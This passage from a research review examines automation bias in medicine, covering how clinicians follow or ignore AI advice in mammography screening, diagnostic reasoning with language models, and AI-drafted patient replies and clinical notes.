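The tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues also tested for anchoring, the tendency for a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. They fitted a statistical model that treated each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's unaided estimate and the AI system's. The system's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's. The system's influence grew under a time limit, but the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more.

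This is weaker evidence of bias than Rosbach and colleagues suggest when they take it as confirmation of anchoring. They themselves cite the argument that it is generally rational to give half the weight to independent, well-meant advice, and the system improved the experts' accuracy overall. The model may also underestimate how much weight the experts gave their own judgement, because their unaided estimates were two weeks old.

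The effect of the time limit can be interpreted in two ways. The experts did worse under time pressure when they worked alone, so it made some sense to rely on the system then, and doing so offset part of the loss. But they also relied on its wrong estimates, which would explain why the resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied on the system less, as did those who had been more confident in the unaided session. This agrees with the pattern in Goddard's review, but a study of 28 people adds only modestly to that evidence.

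### Physicians who could learn from their patients

In all of these experiments, clinicians judged advice one case at a time, mostly without finding out whether they had been right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians to test whether feedback would correct the bias.

The physicians imagined treating a rare, invented disease with a new drug. They saw 60 patients one after another. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

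In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 for both. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 70 and 51. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they had the drug, so the correct rating was zero. Physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable the system seemed, but neither measure predicted how often they gave the drug.

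An earlier study by the same researchers had found the same pattern in members of the public, so a medical degree appears to offer little protection. This doesn't show that the physicians were careless, because they had no knowledge of the disease and no reason at the start to suspect the labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds for doubt, and that the physicians probably assumed this one had been validated. The participants were also recruited from an online survey platform, and their status as doctors was self-reported.

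The two mistakes in the second experiment are also distinct. Even without an AI system, people often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. Since no group of physicians worked without labels, the experiment cannot show that the system caused that belief. The labels explain only the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

The gap persisted partly because following the labels changed what the physicians saw. To discover that the drug was useless, they had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the "highly sensitive" group, they left only six or seven of 30 patients untreated on average, too few for a good comparison. Their rating of 68 for that group is close to the 70% recovery rate among the patients they treated, as if they had credited the drug with every recovery. In the other group, they left about 19 patients untreated but still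 rated the useless drug at 47.

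## What did computer-aided detection do to the reading of mammograms?

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer examine mammograms, which are X-rays of the breasts, and decide which women to recall for further tests. They get far less feedback than the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, who learned at once whether each patient had recovered. If a radiologist misses a cancer, it may not be discovered until the woman finds a lump or returns for her next screening. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened has cancer, so a radiologist could use a computer aid for years without learning whether it helped.

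### Two marks per case

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms became available in 1998. The software analysed a digitised copy of the films and marked spots that might be cancer. Readers, meaning the radiologists and other trained staff who interpret mammograms, were supposed to examine the films as usual and then check the marks for anything they had overlooked. The software was meant only to draw attention to a spot, and the reader was to decide whether it was suspicious enough for a recall.

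Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied a widely used product, the R2 ImageChecker, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. In earlier evaluations it had marked about 90% of cancers, but it also placed an average of 2.06 marks per case (four images, two of each breast). Since nearly all screened women are healthy, nearly all of these marks were false. A reader who screened 1,000 women would see about 2,000 marks and have only a handful of cancers to find.

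In the first large British trial of computer-aided detection (CAD), fifty readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with CAD and once without. CAD made no significant difference to their sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) or specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall). Readers may have ignored the software's marks. But the software missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few for Alberdi and colleagues to estimate how readers respond when it fails.

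### Cancers without a mark

Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, half of them with cancer, in which the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had placed no marks on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other eleven. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged all 60 cases with CAD. They recalled 52% of the cancers, while readers with CAD in the earlier trial had recalled an average of 76%. To find out whether the new cases were simply difficult, the researchers had 19 other readers judge them without CAD. This group recalled 68%.

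| Type of case | Cases | Right decisions with CAD | Right decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for unmarked cancers, where readers with CAD made less than half as many right decisions as readers without it. Both groups did badly on these cancers, so most of the errors came from the difficulty of the cases. Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was, and Alberdi and colleagues used their judgements to class six of the cancers as probably undetectable. When those six are excluded, readers made the right decision on unmarked cancers 33% of the time with CAD and 54% without it. But four of the six were unmarked,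 so this comparison covers only five cancers.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The unaided readers did nine points better even on correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped. That difference could be chance, but if it reflects a general difference between the groups, it would explain almost half of the 21-point gap on the five detectable cancers without marks. The unaided readers also recalled 12% of the healthy women whose images had no marks, against 6% for the CAD group, so they seem to have been more willing to recall women in general. But the CAD group included twelve radiologists and the unaided group only six, so it was hardly less qualified.

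Both groups read the same cases, so the unusual mix cannot by itself explain the gap, though it probably affected the gap's size. Readers in the CAD group had used the software in the earlier trial, when it missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. The experiment is good evidence of how readers may respond when a familiar tool suddenly gets much worse, but it cannot show how many cancers they would miss in ordinary practice.

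### Is it irrational to be reassured by a missing mark?

In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues consider several ways in which a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. Readers may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, which would be the usual omission error. They may also notice a doubtful spot and then dismiss it because the software has not marked it. Researchers who observed readers at work saw them use missing marks in this way, although the product's label warned against it. Less obviously, readers who know they will see the marks may become quicker to dismiss doubtful spots beforehand. They could look at the films first, as instructed, and never reverse a decision because of a missing mark, yet still recall fewer women than they would unaided.

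Readers can reasonably be reassured when the software marks nothing on a case. If it places two marks on the average case, a case with none is unusual and therefore informative. The original trial used three sets of 60 cases, and about a third of the cases had cancer. In each set, the software left six to eleven healthy cases unmarked, but only one or two cancers. The chance of cancer in an unmarked case was therefore between 8% and 25%, compared with about a third across all cases.

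But a missing mark is least informative for the cancers that readers find hardest. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) divided the trial's 60 cancers by how many readers missed them without CAD. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. If a reader is unsure whether a spot is a hard cancer or something harmless, a missing mark can lower the odds of cancer by about a quarter at most, because the software left about 73% of the harder cancers unmarked. The reduction would be that large only if the software never marked similar harmless spots. It marks many of them, so the true reduction is smaller.

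This estimate is rough because it is based on only 15 hard cancers, but it suggests why the sensible habit of trusting an unmarked image can cause harm. Readers learn from hundreds of healthy women that an unmarked image is usually normal. They have little chance to learn that the absence of a mark is almost no help in judging the spots they are unsure of.

### Help for weaker readers and harm for stronger ones

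Povyakalo and colleagues also reexamined the original trial's finding of no average effect. They scored each reader's unaided skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They then fitted two statistical models, one to the readings with CAD and one to those without. Each model estimated the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, and the difference between the two estimates was the effect of CAD.

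Effects in opposite directions had offset each other in the average. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones (3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, those six had recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the other readers 29%, so CAD appears to have eliminated their advantage.

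Computer-aided detection helped in a much larger group of readings than it harmed. A gain of 1.6 percentage points on nearly 2,000 readings is about 32 extra recalls of women with cancer, while a loss of 14.5 points on about 90 readings is about 13 fewer. The net effect in a real screening programme would depend on its readers and on how many of its cancers are hard to see.

This was an exploratory analysis, and the researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing where the effects appeared. The six best readers may also have been partly lucky in the unaided session, in which case they would have done worse the next time with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08 among 50 readers, so the correlation may well be real.

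*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), an earlier analysis of the same trial, deals better with the problem of luck because it measured readers' skill over both sessions instead of only the unaided one. It used the paper forms on which readers had drawn the spots they found suspicious. The best 10% to 20% of readers again did worse with CAD, this time on moderately difficult cancer spots. The software had marked these spots correctly, so following it would have helped. The researchers suggest that the marks distracted skilled readers, or that these readers had seen so many false marks that they took a mark on a doubtful spot as a sign of another false alarm. Some of the harm to strong readers may therefore have come from underreliance rather than automation bias.

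The forms also provide a better estimate of the effect of missing marks, because the same people read the same images with and without CAD, in random order. With CAD, readers rated a cancer spot as suspicious 3.7 percentage points less often than they did unaided if the software had not correctly marked the spot, and 2.0 points more often if it had. The 3.7-point drop is much smaller than the gap in the 2004 experiment, probably because the software failed less often in this trial and the same people did both sets of readings.

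Other laboratories found similar effects. The handbook chapter describes a study by Taplin and colleagues (2006), in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. They were more likely to detect visible cancers that the software had marked, and less likely to detect those it had not. Zheng and colleagues added artificial marks to mammograms for seven radiologists, varying how many cancers were left unmarked and how many marks were false. The radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas when the marks were less accurate. Because the researchers controlled the marks, this is the most direct evidence that inaccurate marks cause missed cancers.

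### CAD in routine use

Studies of CAD in clinics had mixed results. Alberdi and colleagues list three in which radiologists found significantly more cancers with the software, and others in which it made little difference. One of the largest studies, by Fenton and colleagues (2007), covered more than 200,000 women at 43 US screening centres over four years. With CAD, radiologists recalled more women and ordered more biopsies, but the share of cancers they found did not rise to match, and their overall accuracy fell. The study reviewed past clinical decisions, so differences between the radiologists who used CAD and those who did not could have affected the results.

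Fenton and colleagues found that CAD did harm mainly by leading radiologists to recall more healthy women, but in the 2004 experiment readers with CAD recalled fewer healthy women than the unaided group. The proportion of cancers in the test sets may explain the difference. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists reread old screening mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The original radiologists had correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women, but the new readers cleared only 67% without software. Readers who would recall a third of healthy women could be reassured by software in many cases. In ordinary screening, where readers recall very few healthy women, software is more likely to add recalls through its false marks than to prevent them.

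### Wrong categories instead of missing marks

Newer systems can offer an overall judgement as well as marks. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

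| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings, correct suggestion | Right ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each of these large differences combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it does not show how much accuracy the radiologists lost because of the wrong ones. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, for example, correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. If they would have rated 40% correctly, correct suggestions added about 40 points and wrong ones took away about 20. The two columns also come from different mammograms, which may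 not have been equally difficult.

The missing baseline also makes the effect of experience hard to interpret. Very experienced radiologists may have resisted the wrong suggestions better, or they may have been better at rating those twelve mammograms. A separate measure partly supports the first explanation. When the suggested category was higher than the true one, inexperienced radiologists moved further towards it than either of the other groups. Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. But 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest.

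### New roles for AI in screening

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish three ways to use AI in a screening programme where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. AI can replace one of the two, sort mammograms by risk before anyone reads them, or show its findings while a radiologist decides, as the older software did. These uses create different opportunities for automation bias. If AI replaces a reader and the remaining radiologist can't see its answer, it cannot influence that radiologist until the two disagree and someone has to settle the case. If AI sorts the mammograms, a radiologist who knows that a case is in the low-risk group has a reason to expect to find nothing before opening it.

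The largest source of evidence is the Swedish trial MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and AI support reduced their reading workload by 44%. If every mammogram in the AI group still had at least one human reader, that reduction means nearly nine in ten had only one.

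MASAI also provides evidence on omission errors. If AI support had led radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have caught, more cancers should have been found between screenings. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so AI support was not meaningfully worse by the trial's standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These results are much better than those Fenton and colleagues found for early CAD.

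Radiologists in the MASAI trial may still have shown automation bias, missing some cancers because the AI system had missed them, while finding a larger number with its help. The total number of cancers found matters more for the women as a group, but it depends on the system staying as accurate as it was in the trial. MASAI tested one system in one country, and its published analyses do not cover deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

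### Cancers that modern AI misses

Reader studies can isolate the cases that AI gets wrong. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial system's scores and marks. Two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed any that either had flagged. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, but they also cleared 71 more healthy women.

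Individual readers switched from flagging a mammogram to clearing it 168 times, and from clearing to flagging only six times. About two-thirds of the switches to clearing were right. The AI system had been set up for ordinary screening, where cancers are rare, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues concluded that it shifted the radiologists towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity. Much of that influence corrected the readers' tendency to flag too many women in a set with many cancers.

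Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found a much larger effect on cancers that AI had missed. Ten experienced readers from the English screening programme judged 60 cases, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the system had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Unlike Dratsch and colleagues, Taib and colleagues used a commercial AI system and tested the same readers on the same cases without AI.

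On the 14 healthy cases that the system wrongly marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, although they should have recalled more of these women if they were simply following the system. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. The system marked three places on a healthy woman's images, but gave them suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on her images without AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured readers despite the marks.

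Readers may also have become less inclined to recall anyone in the second session, whatever the software displayed. No group read the cases twice without AI, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Rereading alone can change many decisions. In the original British trial of CAD, Alberdi and colleagues found that the same reader made different recall decisions about the same case 28% of the time. Random changes of that kind would not produce a large fall, but a general shift towards fewer recalls could.

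Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. When the system had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without, which the researchers interpret as a less active search. This 6% drop seems small compared with the loss in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and discounted it, or looked without taking it in, as Manzey's participants did. However, the overall rate does not show whether readers looked at the cancer itself.

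AI can also direct attention well. In an experiment described by Hall (2025), twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without an AI system. With it, they spent longer looking at the areas that contained lesions and distinguished cancers from healthy cases slightly better overall, although neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly. Less experienced readers may benefit more. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists reviewed their own earlier ratings with AI output. They changed only 9.7% of the ratings, but among the breasts that experts rated suspicious, the share that the trainees also rated suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the images again, since nobody did the second review without AI.

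### When AI reads first

Radiologists do not necessarily trust software more than colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists made final decisions after seeing a first reader's annotations, which came from either an AI system or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew the source of the first reading (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%). Final decisions were still less accurate after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%), mainly because the AI system had raised more false alarms.

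The second readers were better at dismissing false alarms than at finding missed cancers. Across AI and human first readings, they overturned 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI system had correctly marked.

Radiologists' apparent scepticism towards AI may partly reflect the kinds of mistakes it made. They rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, which are comparatively easy to recognise, but only 21% of those about benign masses.

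## How often do clinicians follow a language model's mistakes?

A language model can give doctors a diagnosis with reasons, or draft a note or letter for them. Errors in diagnostic advice are easier to study than errors in drafts, because researchers can plant them in advice on written cases with known answers.

### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half of the physicians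 the model's unmodified recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to the other half. Reviewers scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each physician was in.

| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
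| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the planted errors affected scores only on the other three, they lowered the reasoning score on those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not have been misled by it, so the drop was probably larger among physicians who consulted it, perhaps around 40 points.

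Like the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group also had ChatGPT's advice, so the 14-point difference combines the loss of good advice with the harm of bad advice. KAUST's talk announcement, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), incorrectly describes the difference as a fall relative to unassisted physicians.

An earlier trial by the same group allows a rough guess at the missing baseline. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* involved 60 physicians, and KAUST reports a gain of 27.5 points. All 60 had been trained in AI, so the gain must have come from access to the model, although the announcement credits the training. This gain is almost the same size as the estimated loss of 28 points on the flawed cases. The planted errors may therefore have roughly cancelled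 the model's benefit, leaving physicians with about the same scores they would have had without it. This is only a guess, because the two trials used different physicians and perhaps different cases, but it is compatible with the published scores.

The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The training may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained a serious error, and errors this frequent may have made physicians more alert than they would be with a tool in regular use.

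### Wrong risk estimates in breast imaging

Planted errors affected junior doctors much more than senior ones in a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents judged 15 invented breast-imaging cases from written descriptions of the findings, without images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated the cases, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the right answers. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. The estimate fit the case in one version and was deliberately wrong in the other, usually by about 40 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

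| Residents | Right management, fitting estimate | Right management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| All (20) | 84.0% | 67.3% |

Early-stage residents chose the wrong management in 41 of 75 cases when the estimate was wrong, so they followed the wrong suggestion in at most 55% of those cases. They also chose wrongly in 17 of 75 cases when the estimate was correct, so part of the 55% reflects a lack of skill. Their accuracy fell most in cancer cases, from 23 of 25 with a correct estimate to 12 of 25 with a wrong one.

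The advanced residents hardly changed at all, but in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did badly when the suggestion was wrong. The difference may be due to the effort needed to check a suggestion. Dratsch's radiologists had to find and interpret the signs of disease in an image, while the residents were given the signs in words and only needed to know what such findings usually mean. Advanced residents had learned that, so they could reject a wrong estimate easily.

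Residents sometimes followed estimates they distrusted. On a scale of one to five, their median confidence was 4 in correct estimates and 2 in wrong ones. Yet when they saw a wrong estimate and still classified the findings correctly, they chose the management that matched the estimate about a fifth of the time. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees hand over responsibility when a decision has consequences for a patient. When the estimate was too high, residents may also have followed it for fear of missing a cancer, because an unnecessary biopsy may seem the safer mistake.

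The experiment resembles the older studies of decision-support tools more than its title suggests, because residents saw a percentage and a brief interpretation and could not question the model or read its reasoning. Each group had only ten residents, so the true difference between junior and senior doctors could easily be larger or smaller than the one observed.

### Errors that the model made by itself

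In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors that a system made on its own, rather than planting errors and deciding how plausible to make them. The system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, and a language model then answers from those passages and cites them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave a first answer alone, saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and then gave a final answer. Nobody had told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

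Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts can be sorted in the same way as the hundred X-rays in the earlier example:

| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, physicians were right 52% of the time before they saw its answer and 34% afterwards. They had started with the right answer in 48 of these cases and switched to a wrong one in 17, or 35%. Those 17 switches make up only about 2% of all decisions, because CORA was usually right. Chanda and colleagues report 23 switches from right to wrong in total, but in the other six CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so the physicians were not following a mistake by CORA.

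Of the 17 switches away from a right answer, 15 were among the 23 cases where the physician thought a citation supported the wrong answer, and only 2 were among the 25 cases where the physician thought none did. Some of these errors do not fit the definition of automation bias well, because the physicians had opened the evidence and misjudged it. Their ratings of the citations may also have followed the decision instead of causing it, since a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing would be more likely to see support for it in the text.

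Physicians were probably more careful in the experiment than they would be in a clinic, because they had to commit to an answer first and then assess every cited passage before they could change it. But no group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some changes might have happened anyway. In the experiment, CORA used Llama 4 Scout, a freely downloadable model. With GPT-5, it answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly. Physicians would see fewer errors with a stronger model, though they might also check for them less carefully.

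People may not notice when a model has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved.

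### Good advice that physicians did not use

Physicians in the CORA experiment got more questions wrong through underreliance than through overreliance. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one, and switched to CORA's wrong answer 17 times. If they had always copied CORA, they would have got 87.5% of the questions right instead of 82.6%.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians at the end of 2023. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4 therefore gained almost nothing from a tool that was better than they were at these cases. The scores don't show whether they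 rejected its right answers or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

Later trials found larger benefits, though not consistently. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a second trial by Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about managing patients, but they took longer and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* also cites a pooled analysis by Wang and colleagues in which language models improved clinicians' diagnostic performance on average, with wide variation between studies and a substantial risk that disappointing results had gone unpublished. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, found that physicians working with medical AI did no better than the AI alone.

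The earlier Pakistani trial found a gain of 27.5 points, far more than the two points that Goh and colleagues found. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that physicians may benefit more when they have had AI training or when they work collaboratively with the model. A trial that compared AI-first with clinician-first diagnosis drew on the same idea. If physicians do learn to use good advice more readily, the model's remaining errors could also do more harm, because physicians would be more willing to follow them, unless they also get better at telling good advice from bad.

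### Drafts that a clinician has to check

When a model drafts a document, the clinician's task changes from answering a question to proofreading. Health systems rely on this proofreading, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI text effectively and consistently.

Most of the 20 primary care physicians in an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) missed serious errors in drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the other attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach virus when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis,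 a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four physicians per draft edited the text but left the error in. Because clinicians can edit a draft without checking it, editing rates are an unreliable measure of how carefully they read.

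The experiment had no group that wrote replies from scratch. Some physicians might have missed the diabetic emergency without a draft, but few would have made the same spelling mistake in the name of a medicine. The draft about the stomach virus also gave physicians an explanation they would otherwise have had to think of themselves. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

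*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared physician-written and AI-written summaries of 100 past admissions to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The AI summaries came from OpenAI models built into the records software. Ten residents edited both kinds. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary, and did not know whether a physician or AI had written it.

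The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. They found fewer invented or mistaken statements in the physician-drafted version in 26% of the comparisons, fewer in the AI-drafted version in 9.5%, and no difference in 64.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the edited AI summaries were more complete.

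The experiment shows that three minutes of editing left errors in the summaries, but not that residents examined AI text less critically. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* connects the results with a tendency to trust polished AI text. However, the residents did not know which summaries came from a model, so they could not have trusted a text because of its source unless they recognised the style. Nobody compared the accuracy of the drafts before editing, so the AI drafts may have started with more errors, and residents may have corrected the same share of errors in both sets of drafts. Many of the mistakes concerned the order of events, and Small and colleagues trace these partly to the limited amount of text that the models of the time could process at once.

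For radiology reports, the available figures mostly measure the quality of the drafts. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found faulty sentences in 12.3% of AI-written reports and 11.0% of the radiologists' original reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a larger chest X-ray study, in which reviewers judged that findings were missing in 18.5% of their readings of AI reports and 17.8% of their readings of radiologists' reports. Drafts of this quality would leave a radiologist with few errors to correct, but these rates do not show how many of those errors a busy radiologist would overlook.

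### Drafts in everyday use

In practice, clinicians use drafted replies less readily than the experiment by Biro and colleagues might suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. If clinicians keep only the best drafts, they will send fewer errors than the experiment's participants, who had to work through a fixed set. The review does not establish whether clinicians can recognise a bad draft that reads well.

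AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have spread faster. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most notes before signing, most heavily in the section on diagnosis and treatment. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports corrections that included names, doses and details of tests, all of which can change the meaning of a note.

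Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. Of the 356 drafts the physicians rated, about a third had some fault, and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it, and another left out a scan that the doctor had discussed.

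The software's supplier provided editing figures for 960 of the notes. Physicians left 14.9% of these notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. The risk to patients depends on which notes went unedited. Since two-thirds of the rated drafts had no faults, physicians could have left 15% of all drafts alone and still corrected every error. If they left drafts unedited without regard to quality, about eight notes in every 1,000 would have had a serious error and no edits.

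Because the physicians rated drafts of their own consultations, any error they failed to notice would be missing from the error count as well as from their edits. An outside audit avoids this problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some real and some scripted, and had AI models search the resulting 565 notes for errors and then try to refute each finding. They verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes. Some notes on telephone calls reported a physical examination, which the scribe had constructed from what the patient said.

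Fox and colleagues found failures in between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes, depending on the standard they applied. Their audit and the Davis pilot both examined drafts, so neither measured how many errors remained after a doctor had signed the note. To find out, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the consultations, and with notes that doctors had written without a scribe.

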